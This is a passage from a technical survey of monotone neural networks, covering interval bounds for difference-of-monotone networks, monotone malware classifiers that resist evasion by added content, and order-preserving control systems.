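for x between −3 and 3. It has six turning points. Its exact range has a width of about 2.07, but its total variation is about 4.05, so the best enclosure from a difference is nearly twice as wide as the exact range. On a smaller box with no turning point, the total variation equals the width of the exact range.

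Cutting a box into smaller ones can therefore narrow the enclosure, as Yang and colleagues point out. If we cut the tent function's box at 1, the split into min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0) gives the exact range, [0, 1], on both halves. The split with g(x) = x still gives [−1, 2] on the right half, so that split needs many more cuts.

The total-variation limit applies only to differences of monotone functions. Tahir (2023), in *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions*, describes a function d that always gives the exact range of f. Its value d(x, y) is the minimum of f between x and y if x is smaller, and the maximum otherwise. But evaluating this d requires solving the original problem. Some functions have a simpler d. For the tent function, d(x, y) = min(x, 2 − y, 1) rises in x, falls in y and gives exactly [0, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues leave such forms to future work.

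### Training both parts together

Fingerhut and colleagues build g and h as two sign-constrained networks and subtract their outputs. Each hidden layer has 32 units, divided equally among ReLU, reflected ReLU and tanh. If a network has several outputs, each output has its own pair of subnetworks.

The subtraction removes the restriction to monotone functions, because large enough sign-constrained networks can approximate both parts of the slope-based split given above.

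Training minimises

(prediction error)² + β × (width of the enclosure),

where the enclosure covers a small box around a training input. The weight β sets how much a narrow enclosure counts relative to an accurate prediction. One evaluation gives the error and two give the width, so a training step takes only a few times as much computation as ordinary training. The penalty discourages the network from putting the same rise into both g and h. In practice, Fingerhut and colleagues raise β in stages, so that the network fits the data before the penalty takes full effect.

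They tested the method on the curve above, a version of it with up to 100 inputs, a swinging pendulum, and two tanks in which water flows from one to the other. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain. These are the results without the penalty, averaged over ten training runs:

| Task | Layers | Ordinary network | Difference of monotone networks |
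|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2 | 0.9837 | 0.9858 |
| Curve | 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9895 |
| Curve | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9964 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9878 |
| Pendulum | 8 | 0.9931 | 0.9868 |
| Tanks | 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
| Tanks | 8 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 |

The values of R² differ by at most about 0.01, and Fingerhut and colleagues conclude that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. But when R² is this close to 1, a small difference can correspond to a large relative change in error. On the curve with four layers, the ordinary network leaves 0.02% of the variation unexplained and the difference network leaves about 1%, about fifty times as much.

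The method of keeping the weights non-negative also affects the fit. The networks in the table use the absolute values of their weights. When Fingerhut and colleagues instead reset negative weights to zero every 30 passes through the data, about a third of the weights ended up at exactly zero, and R² on the curve fell from 0.98 to 0.76.

### Width and running time

Fingerhut and colleagues compared their enclosures with those from four other methods, applied to the same networks. One was IBP, and the others keep track of some of the links between units:

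- Zonotopes describe a layer's possible values as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1, and each activation adds new variables to cover its approximation error.
- CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, traces straight lines that bound each activation back to the inputs.
- α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of some of these lines by gradient descent to make the final interval as narrow as possible.

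*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main methods, and α-CROWN as slower but the tightest of those that do not search for an exact answer. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports that the tool that won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025 is based on α-CROWN.

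The next table gives the width of each enclosure divided by the width of the output range that Fingerhut and colleagues found by sampling. A value of 1 means that the enclosure is exact. Sampling can miss extreme outputs, so the true ratios may be slightly lower. The networks fit the curve, had no width penalty in training, and received inputs that could vary by 0.05 in either direction:

| Layers | Two corners or IBP | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
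|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The corner enclosure is by far the widest in shallow networks, but at six and eight layers it is narrower than the zonotope and CROWN enclosures. α-CROWN is nearly exact at every depth. At eight layers, the corner enclosure is 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's, but its two corner evaluations took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 53.8 for CROWN and 4,330 for α-CROWN. In separate software, Fingerhut and colleagues found that zonotopes took 32 times as long as the corner method.

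α-CROWN is therefore the better choice for a few boxes, when a few seconds do not matter. The corner method suits tasks that involve thousands of boxes or require an answer within a fraction of a millisecond. Anyone who already uses IBP gets the same bounds from these networks without changing software, because the narrow enclosures come from the architecture.

Shallow networks probably do poorly because of the limits of sign-constrained layers. To avoid cancellation, g has to rise where f rises and stay flat where f falls, while h has to rise where f falls and stay flat where f rises. As we saw earlier, a single hidden layer of ReLU and reflected ReLU units cannot be flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so it has trouble fitting functions that alternate between flat and rising stretches. Deeper networks can fit them more easily.

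The small boxes also help the corner method. A randomly placed box 0.1 wide contains one of the curve's six turning points only about one time in ten, and in the other cases an exact enclosure is possible in principle.

For someone who has not yet chosen an architecture, the more natural alternative is an ordinary network with zonotopes. Fingerhut and colleagues compared the two options in another ten runs. Between two layers and eight, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.38 for zonotopes on ordinary networks and fell from 5.92 to 1.19 for corner enclosures. With three layers, the corner enclosure was narrower only if the input could vary by about 1 or more in each direction, but with six layers, 0.025 was typically enough.

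### The effect of the penalty

The width penalty largely solves the problem for three-layer networks:

| β | Curve: R² | Curve: width ratio | Tanks: R² | Tanks: width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9846 | 1.821 | 0.9999 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.9857 | 1.024 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.9883 | 1.004 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9803 | 1.000 | 0.9852 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.9392 | 1.000 | 0.8646 | 1.000 |

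A small penalty removes nearly all the excess width with little or no loss of accuracy. Once the enclosure matches the range, a larger penalty can reduce the width only by making f vary less, so accuracy falls. The best β depends on the task, since 0.01 is enough for the tanks but 0.05 works better for the curve.

The penalty cannot compensate for every choice of subnetwork. Fingerhut and colleagues also tried the monotone design used in the LHCb trigger, which limits a network's slopes and adds a linear term steep enough to outweigh any decrease. With two inputs, the width ratio was 19.4, compared with 1.045 for sign-constrained subnetworks. The linear terms in g and h probably account for most of the extra width, even though they cancel in f.

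### More inputs and repeated predictions

To test more inputs, Fingerhut and colleagues used a function in which two inputs have a curved effect and all the others have a small positive linear one. When every input varied by 0.5 in each direction, the width ratio rose slowly, from 1.045 with two inputs to 1.073 with 20 and 1.167 with 100. With only the two curved-effect inputs varying, it stayed below 1.05.

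For zonotopes on ordinary networks, the ratio was 1.77 with 20 inputs and 360 with 100. However, at least one of the ordinary networks with 100 inputs had an R² below 0.9, and Fingerhut and colleagues' rule excludes such cases from comparisons, so the evidence from accurate networks extends only to 20 inputs. The function is also an easy test because it is monotone in all but two inputs.

They then used the tank network to predict many steps ahead, taking each step's enclosure as the input box for the next. The corner enclosure stayed close to the sampled water levels. With zonotopes and an ordinary eight-layer network, the median enclosure size passed one million after eleven steps, although 19 of the 60 runs stayed below 10.

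The tanks suit the corner method particularly well because, with a constant inflow, higher water levels now lead to higher levels later, so the function the network has to learn is monotone. The change in the levels need not be monotone, and when the network predicted the change, its width ratio at eight layers was 1.37, compared with 1.08 when it predicted the levels themselves. Fingerhut and colleagues did not test the corner method on repeated predictions for the pendulum, whose motion does not preserve order in this way.

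All these enclosures bound only the network's output. A guarantee about the real water levels would also require a bound on the network's prediction error.

### Classification

Fingerhut and colleagues tested only regression networks. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) found that the same construction can also classify handwritten digits accurately. A fully connected difference of monotone networks reached a median accuracy of 98.55%, compared with 98.39% for a single unconstrained network. With convolutional networks, the difference reached 98.06% and the unconstrained network 99.19%. They did not compute output bounds.

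Such bounds would lose some information when we compare classes. If two scores are g₁ − h₁ and g₂ − h₂, their difference is

(g₁ + h₂) − (h₁ + g₂),

which is again one monotone function minus another. But the lower end of its enclosure is simply the lower end for class 1 minus the upper end for class 2. Taking the difference before computing the bounds therefore gains nothing over comparing the two enclosures, unless we first remove terms that the two parts have in common.

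### Splitting a network after training

These ideas also apply to a network that is already trained. In *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, Meyer starts from bounds on the output's slope in each input. The method treats the output as increasing in an input if the midpoint of its slope interval is positive, and as decreasing if the midpoint is negative. It evaluates the network at the two corresponding corners, then widens the resulting range at both ends to allow for slopes of the opposite sign. For each input, it extends each end by the largest magnitude of a wrong-sign slope times the width of that input's range.

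For the tent function, the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the input range is 2 wide. Both corner values are 0, so the enclosure is [−2, 2]. For the output z = h₁ − h₂ from the earlier sections, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the slope intervals are [−1, 2] and [−1, 3]. The corner values are −1 and 1, and each input widens the interval between them by 1 at both ends, giving [−3, 3]. This is wider than both the IBP enclosure, [−2, 2], and the exact range, [−1, 4/3].

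Meyer avoids such losses by applying the method to every run of consecutive layers and keeping the overlap of the resulting intervals. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) proves in general form that this is valid, because the overlap of two enclosures is also an enclosure. In Meyer's tests, the final interval was never wider than IBP's, and on networks that recognize handwritten digits it was 10 to 1,000 times narrower.

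Meyer's bounds were at least as narrow as CROWN's for 70.4% of images on networks with two hidden layers, but for only 15.6% on networks with six. Computing them took 15 to 69 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 to 10 for Meyer's version of CROWN. The method's main advantage is that it accepts activations such as SiLU, which fall before they rise. To add an activation, the user supplies only its formula, its derivative and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest.

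Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network explicitly. They represent the value of each unit as p − q and update both numbers layer by layer:

1. Start with p = x and q = 0 for each input.
2. For a positive weight, add the weighted p to the next unit's p and the weighted q to its q. For a negative weight, use its absolute value and swap p and q.
3. Add a positive bias to p, or the absolute value of a negative bias to q.
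4. At a ReLU, replace p by max(p, q) and keep q, because ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q.

No step lowers p or q when an input rises, so the final p and q are monotone functions whose difference is the original network. Every ReLU network therefore has such a split. But the split can be a poor one. We can write the tent function as 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), for which the procedure gives g(x) = x + 2 and h(x) = 2 max(x, 1). The enclosure on [0, 2] is

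[2 − 4, 4 − 2] = [−2, 2],

while IBP on the same network gives [−1, 1].

This split can give looser bounds than IBP when a unit is always off. On the same box, ReLU(−x − 1) is always 0, and IBP gives the exact range [0, 0]. The split represents the unit as p − q with p = q = x + 1. This difference is 0 at every input, but combining values from opposite corners gives [−2, 2].

Terms that cancel in p − q remain in both p and q, so the two can grow very large in deep networks. Zimmermann and Loho use the split to show which parts of an image support a classification, so they can recentre both numbers whenever they grow too large without changing the difference. But if the shift depends on the input, the two parts may no longer be monotone, so the corner bound does not apply.

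A closely related procedure in *DCEmbed* (2026) splits a network into two convex functions. It leaves the first layer unsplit, so that layer's negative weights remain and the two functions need not be monotone. They would therefore not give a corner bound.

Finding the best split of a trained network is hard in general, because the width of that split equals the network's total variation. The previous section described a network that is 0 everywhere if a logical formula has no solution and otherwise reaches both 0 and 1. Its total variation is zero only in the first case, so a fast way to compute total variation would also decide whether the formula has a solution. Fingerhut and colleagues avoid this computation by learning g and h along with f, but their method requires training a new network.

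## Using monotone classifiers to stop malware evasion by added content

A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign. Malware authors can modify a program to evade detection, but the program still has to do its job. In an additive attack, they add content and remove nothing. This is usually easy, because a program can contain text, imported functions or whole sections that it never uses. Removing content is harder. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its authors can't leave those operations out.

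A safe radius covers only small changes, so it is of little use against attacks that add content. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that an altered picture must still look right to a person, whereas nobody looks at the bytes of a program. The attacker can therefore add as much content as they like.

Ordinary detectors are vulnerable because they treat some content as evidence that a program is benign. Suppose a detector computes

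score = 3 × (deletes backups) + 2 × (encrypts files) − 2 × (has a help page) − 2 × (has a print menu),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and flags any program that scores above 2. A program that deletes backups and encrypts files scores 5. With a help page and a print menu added, it scores 1 and escapes, although it does the same damage. If the last two weights were zero or positive, the score would stay at 5 or more whatever the author added.

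More generally, suppose that adding content never lowers a feature and that the score is monotone in every feature. The one-sided guarantee described earlier then implies that a detector that flags the original program also flags every enlarged version, even if the attacker knows every weight. The guarantee covers only malware that the detector already flags.

### Choosing features that can only grow

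The guarantee depends on the features as much as on the weights. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) considered how easily a malware author could change each feature of a Windows program. They used only yes-or-no features and kept those that are hard to change, or easy to change in one direction only. They dropped those that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts.

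They redefined several other features so that an attacker can only raise them:

- **Imported libraries.** A program can load a library when it starts or while it runs, and an author can easily swap one method for the other. A single feature now covers both.
- **Packers.** These tools hide a program's contents by compressing or encrypting them. With one feature per packer, switching packers would lower one of the features, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
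- **Counts.** The number of files opened becomes a series of yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32 files".
- **Digital signatures.** An author can remove a trusted company's signature but can hardly obtain one. The feature is therefore 1 when the signature is missing, which is the sign flip used earlier for income.

Gimenez and colleagues state the general argument as two propositions. P ≤ P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into P′ through any number of the changes available to them. Let φ(P) be the program's list of features, f the score and τ the threshold. A detector is robust if f(φ(P)) ≥ τ and P ≤ P′ together imply f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

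The first proposition is that a detector is robust if both its feature map φ and its score f are monotone. If P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) because the attacker's changes never lower a feature, and f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)) because f is monotone.

The second proposition is the converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotone function of suitably transformed features. The proof sorts the feature vectors by score and maps them to new vectors that increase in the same order. The original score is then a monotone function of the new features.

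This proof has a small gap. It assumes that the attacker cannot lower the score at all, but robustness is defined only as the attacker being unable to lower it below the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a robust detector's score could still fall from 9 to 8.

The proposition does hold for the yes-or-no decision, and the proof is much shorter. It uses the decision itself as the only new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature can never decrease, and the detector returns it unchanged. A monotone form therefore always exists, but this construction needs a robust detector to start with. The proposition also does not require a robust detector to be monotone in its original features.

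### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues tested their method on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They used boosted trees instead of a neural network, but the guarantee is the same. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000.

On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of benign programs. An ordinary detector caught 74.6% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. However, the ordinary detector also had about twice as many features, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the monotone constraint from the effect of having fewer features.

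Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file. They trained it on two million files, then attacked it by adding an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files and using the network's gradients to choose the bytes. They also tested a linear detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences, and spam filters attacked with words typical of ordinary email:

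| Detector | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Six-byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The accuracy columns are for unmodified files and messages. MalConv lost accuracy mostly because it missed more malware. The share it caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct hardly changed. Signs that a program is benign still help set the threshold during training, but they no longer count in individual decisions, so a malicious program with few suspicious features passes as benign.

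The image results were much weaker. An attacker can darken or brighten any pixel, so images have no equivalent of content that can only grow. Fleshman and colleagues constrained only the final layers of their image classifiers, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.3% to 91.6%. The attacks they tested could no longer produce a chosen wrong label with more than about 30% confidence. But low-confidence errors became easier to cause, and Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat the defence.

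In one case, the constraint reduced accuracy very little. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, trained networks with two hidden layers, with and without the non-negative constraint, on 129,013 Android apps, using yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests. An attack that could only switch features on succeeded for 96.7% of the malware against the ordinary network and 0% against the non-negative one. Both networks missed 6.29% of unmodified malware. The share of benign apps wrongly flagged rose from 0.21% to 0.75%, which is still low but more than three times as high. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, and the best such network did worse on every measure.

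### Detecting malware while it runs

Some detectors monitor a program as it runs and stop it once its score crosses a threshold. The log of the program's actions keeps growing even when nobody is trying to evade detection, so a non-monotone detector may flag the program at one moment and clear it at the next.

In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues built a detector whose score never falls as the event log grows. It looks for patterns of events and the files or addresses they involve. New log lines can add or extend patterns but never remove them. The network uses non-negative weights to turn each pattern into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest value in each position across all patterns. Averages or minimums would not work because a new pattern can lower them.

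They trained on 2.9 million logs and tested on 1.2 million. They measured AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for credit scores, on pairs of one malicious and one benign log. In the real-time test, a log's score is the highest it reaches at any point:

| Detector | AUC, complete logs | AUC, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotone, linear | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotone, deep | 0.992 | 0.992 |
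| Monotone, min-max | 0.994 | 0.994 |

On complete logs, the ordinary network is nearly perfect, while the best monotone one ranks about 0.6% of pairs wrongly. In real time, the ordinary network does barely better than guessing. Its real-time figure comes from only 1,000 logs, because rescoring a log after every line is slow, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to matter.

The ordinary network was trained only on complete logs. Chistyakov and colleagues argue that training on partial logs would not solve the problem, because a malicious program may behave harmlessly for a long time and nobody can say how its early log should be labeled. The monotone network can be trained without labels for partial logs. In one example, its score for a ransomware program crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files.

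### Running two detectors side by side

Incer and colleagues also tested combining a monotone detector with an ordinary one, flagging a program if either detector does. Each detector needs a stricter threshold, because their false alarms add up. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one caught 69%. Together they caught 73% with about 1% false alarms, nearly as much as the best ordinary detector alone. Additive attacks cannot hide the 56% caught by the monotone detector, but they may hide the other 17 percentage points.

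Microsoft adopted this arrangement for its antivirus software, Defender, in late 2018. Its article *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad* (2019) describes three monotone classifiers running alongside the ordinary ones, and another model that combines all their results. The monotone classifiers catch less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught.

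According to Microsoft, some malware authors impersonate registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and LockerGoga, a ransomware program used against industrial companies, carried a trusted signature obtained this way. Microsoft's monotone classifiers therefore ignore certificates, whereas Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted signature. The judgement that a feature can only grow depends on what attackers can do, so someone has to review it as their abilities change.

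### When adding content lowers a feature

In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv. Fleshman and colleagues traced the remaining 0.6% to padding. MalConv takes fixed-length inputs, so it fills the space after a short file with a special symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, and the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. A section added at the end of the file replaces some of the padding, which removes that evidence.

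*MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) describes a more general problem. MalConv's first step is an embedding layer, which looks up a list of eight numbers for each byte. The byte values and the padding symbol are only labels, so replacing one with another can raise some of the eight numbers and lower others. Making all the numbers non-negative doesn't prevent this. For example, going from (3, 1) to (2, 5) lowers the first number.

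The later layers preserve order, but the embedding layer does not, so the score may fall when new bytes replace padding. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite three studies in which appended bytes let malware evade the non-negative MalConv.

Adding code to a program's source can also change the existing bytes of the compiled file. Kargarnovin and colleagues added unused code to the source of a malicious tool and compiled 2,000 variants. The non-negative MalConv missed 99.92% of them. The researchers attribute this to compilation rearranging the bytes, which removed many of the sequences that MalConv detects.

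Their own detector represents a program by its functions, the calls between them, and the system calls and text strings in each function. With non-negative weights, it caught all 2,000 variants, and its accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 97.4% to 96.4%. This is limited evidence of robustness because all the variants came from one tool.

The detector's guarantee is limited too, because it covers only code added inside existing functions. The network averages its values over all functions, so a new function with low values can lower an average. Average pooling is monotone only when the number of values stays the same. For example, the average of 6 and 4 is 5, but adding a 0 reduces it to about 3.3.

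Histograms fail for the same reason. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the share of each character in a file's readable text. If 30 of 100 characters are the letter x, adding 100 other characters lowers the share of x from 30% to 15%, while its count stays at 30. Gimenez and colleagues therefore advise against such features.

### Deletion, packing and substitution

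Even with well-chosen features, the guarantee does not cover attackers who remove suspicious content. Incer and colleagues consider removal difficult but not impossible, because a malware author may find another way to achieve the same effect. Removal is easier for attackers who have the source code, but Gimenez and colleagues note that some criminals rent their malware and may not have the code.

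Packing can hide most of the evidence at once from a detector that reads only the file, because the file contains the packed version of the program. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their threat model and point to detectors that run the program instead. Kargarnovin and colleagues mention similar problems with programs that decrypt their text or load libraries only while running. Running a suspicious program takes more time and equipment than reading its file, and malware may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

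In a substitution, the attacker replaces one operation with an equivalent one, so one feature falls while another rises. Merging the two features, as Incer and colleagues did for imported libraries, prevents this, but only for substitutions the designer knows about.

All these limits concern changes to the malware itself. Incer and colleagues also assume that attackers have not tampered with the training data.

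### Learning suitable features from known attacks

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand that are difficult to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections in a file. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. None succeeded against a monotone network using these features, but its AUC was only 69.0%. An ordinary network with the same features also resisted every attack and had an AUC of 89.9%. In this test, the monotonicity guarantee lowered AUC by 20.9 points without measurably improving resistance, so its value is in protecting against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

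Their second method, ERDALT, learns the features from examples of attacks. It places a linear layer L, with no bias or activation, in front of a monotone network. For each known attack, let δ be the change it causes in the original features. Training pushes L towards L(δ) ≥ 0, so that no known attack lowers any of the new features.

Suppose an attacker can replace a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one. The count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so δ = (−1, 1). A new feature that weights these counts by w₁ and w₂ changes by w₂ − w₁, so it doesn't decrease if w₂ ≥ w₁. With equal weights, the new feature is proportional to the total number of calls to the two functions, which the substitution doesn't change.

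If L(δ) ≥ 0 for every possible δ, the detector is robust. A series of changes δ₁, …, δₖ alters the new features by

L(δ₁ + … + δₖ) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₖ) ≥ 0,

and the monotone network then cannot return a lower score. The proof requires a finite list of possible changes, all known during training. Histograms do not fit this assumption well, because the effect of added text on a share depends on what the file already contains.

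The next table gives results on the EMBER features. Adversarial training means adding modified malware to the training data, and the last column is the share of malicious programs that none of the attacks could hide:

| Detector | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer and ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
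| ERDALT (linear layer and monotone network) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Vulnerable features removed, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Vulnerable features removed, monotone trees | 86.7% | 100% |

The monotone network without the linear layer was easier to evade than the ordinary one, so constraining the weights does not help if attackers can lower the features. ERDALT largely corrects this, but Gimenez and colleagues did better on both measures with a simpler method. They removed every feature that a known attack had lowered, then trained a random forest, an ordinary classifier that combines many decision trees.

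Only the monotone trees in the last row have a guarantee, and only against the kinds of change that appeared in the examples. Both methods learned from 1,033 modified programs, so a new kind of attack could lower features that seemed safe. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT "empirically robust" rather than certified.

### Taking the maximum over an app's features

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, avoid the need for hand-picked features and examples of attacks. Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the names of the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. It computes a score in four steps:

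1. A ready-made text encoder turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small network, the same for every string, reduces this list to 200 non-negative numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector takes the largest value over all the app's strings.
4. The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maxima plus a constant, with non-negative weights.

Suppose there are only two positions and an app has two strings, with values (3, 0) and (1, 2). The maxima at the two positions are (3, 2). Adding a string with values (0, 1) leaves the maxima unchanged, and adding one with values (0, 4) raises them to (3, 4). Adding a string can't lower them, because the existing strings keep their values.

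Only the last step needs a sign constraint. The text encoder and the small network can have weights of any sign, because the guarantee concerns a set of strings and a larger set that contains it, not two individual strings. MalConv's padding breaks the containment condition, because an added section replaces padding symbols that were already part of the input.

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on 30 later months, retraining it each month with labels for the 400 apps whose predictions were least certain. The test is demanding because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year.

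The five attacks each inserted up to 100 fragments of benign code into each malicious app. Two chose fragments at random, one of them with knowledge of the detector's features. Two others repeatedly queried the detector to guide their choice, and the fifth had full access to the model. Each attack's average success rate against non-monotone detectors was between 61% and 96%. No attack succeeded against a monotone detector.

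The table compares monotone detectors with their ordinary counterparts. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 100% for a perfect detector. In the middle column, the attacker has full access and modifies every malicious app until the detector accepts it, and the modified apps enter the monthly retraining:

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, ordinary, under attack | F1, monotone, with or without attack |
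|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Network with two hidden layers (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 17.4% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

The monotone trees follow Incer and colleagues' method. MalSets scores 14.5 percentage points higher. Its F1 is about 20% lower in relative terms than its ordinary counterpart's, while the others drop by 23% to 65%. Even so, an F1 below 40% means many missed malicious apps or false alarms.

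DeepDrebin has the same design as Kouzemtchenko's network, whose performance fell very little with non-negative weights. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, the same constraint reduced DeepDrebin's F1 by nearly two-thirds. This may be because they tested on later apps than those used in training and gave the network only 10,000 features, compared with about 545,000 in the earlier data. The effect of the constraint on performance depends on the data and the features as well as the classifier.

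Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for a given set of features. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it can catch the malicious app only by flagging the benign one too. This applied to 32% of the malware with the 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features, and 3% with all strings.

However, MalSets's larger vocabulary is not the main reason it outperforms the monotone DeepDrebin. With the same 10,000 features and no text encoder, a monotone network that processes each feature separately and takes the maximum reached an F1 of 36.9%. Adding the text encoder and all strings raised this only to 38.4%. Replacing the maximum with a sum gave 36.3%. The sum is also safe, because the values are non-negative, but it lets many weak signs count as much as one strong sign.

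The value of the constraint depends on how often attackers modify their apps. Without attacks, the unconstrained version of MalSets is better by almost ten percentage points. When attackers modify every malicious app, the monotone version leads by 1.7 points, because monthly retraining teaches the unconstrained version to recognise many of the modified apps. The lead grows to 8.1 points if attackers keep modifying each app until the detector is confident that it is benign, which keeps the app from being chosen for labelling.

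MalSets's guarantee does not cover the removal of malicious features, and neither do the guarantees of the other monotone detectors. Herzog and colleagues also warn that attackers could tamper with the training data by adding malicious features to benign apps. The detector might then learn to give those features less weight, and malware that contains them could pass unmodified.

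## Using monotone networks in control and as safe approximations

Monotonicity helps in malware detection, where a network classifies one program at a time. It also helps a controller keep a physical system safe over many time steps, provided that the system itself preserves order.

Suppose a system changes by the rule

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), w(t)),

where x is its state and w stands for outside influences. The system is monotone if x ≤ y and v ≤ w imply f(x, v) ≤ f(y, w), so a larger state or influence now never gives a smaller state later. A network with non-negative weights that predicts the next state from the current one is also such a system.

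The state of the freeway model in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* is the density of cars in each segment. The flow between two segments is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can accept. Extra cars in a segment either move on or hold up the cars behind them, so they never lower a later density if the time step is short. Some other roads are not monotone. At a fork, for example, a queue for one exit can block cars heading for the other.

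*Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) adds chemical reactions, epidemics and most networks in which a substance flows between compartments to the examples of monotone systems. Some other systems become monotone when we change the sign of certain variables. In the cruise control benchmark of *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026), the gap to the car ahead shrinks as the driver's car speeds up, so we can replace the speed and engine torque of the driver's car with their negatives. Each state variable is both an input and an output of f, so its sign has to change in both places.

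### Bounding a trajectory with two simulations

Suppose two reservoirs exchange water. Every hour, the first keeps 50% of its water and sends 30% to the second, while the second keeps 60% and sends 20% to the first. The rest is lost, and rain adds an amount w between 0 and 1 to the first:

x₁(t + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + w

x₂(t + 1) = 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂

All the coefficients are non-negative, so the system is monotone. If both reservoirs start with between 1 and 2 units, we simulate the low corner without rain and the high corner with the most rain:

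| Hour | Low trajectory (w = 0) | High trajectory (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.9) | (2.4, 1.8) |
| 2 | (0.53, 0.75) | (2.56, 1.8) |

After two hours, the first reservoir holds between 0.53 and 2.56 units and the second between 0.75 and 1.8. The system can reach both the state with the two lower limits and the state with the two upper limits, so each range is exact, however many steps we simulate.

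Without monotonicity, errors build up even if we find the exact range of every variable at each step. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, give this example:

x₁(t + 1) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂(t + 1) = −0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.9

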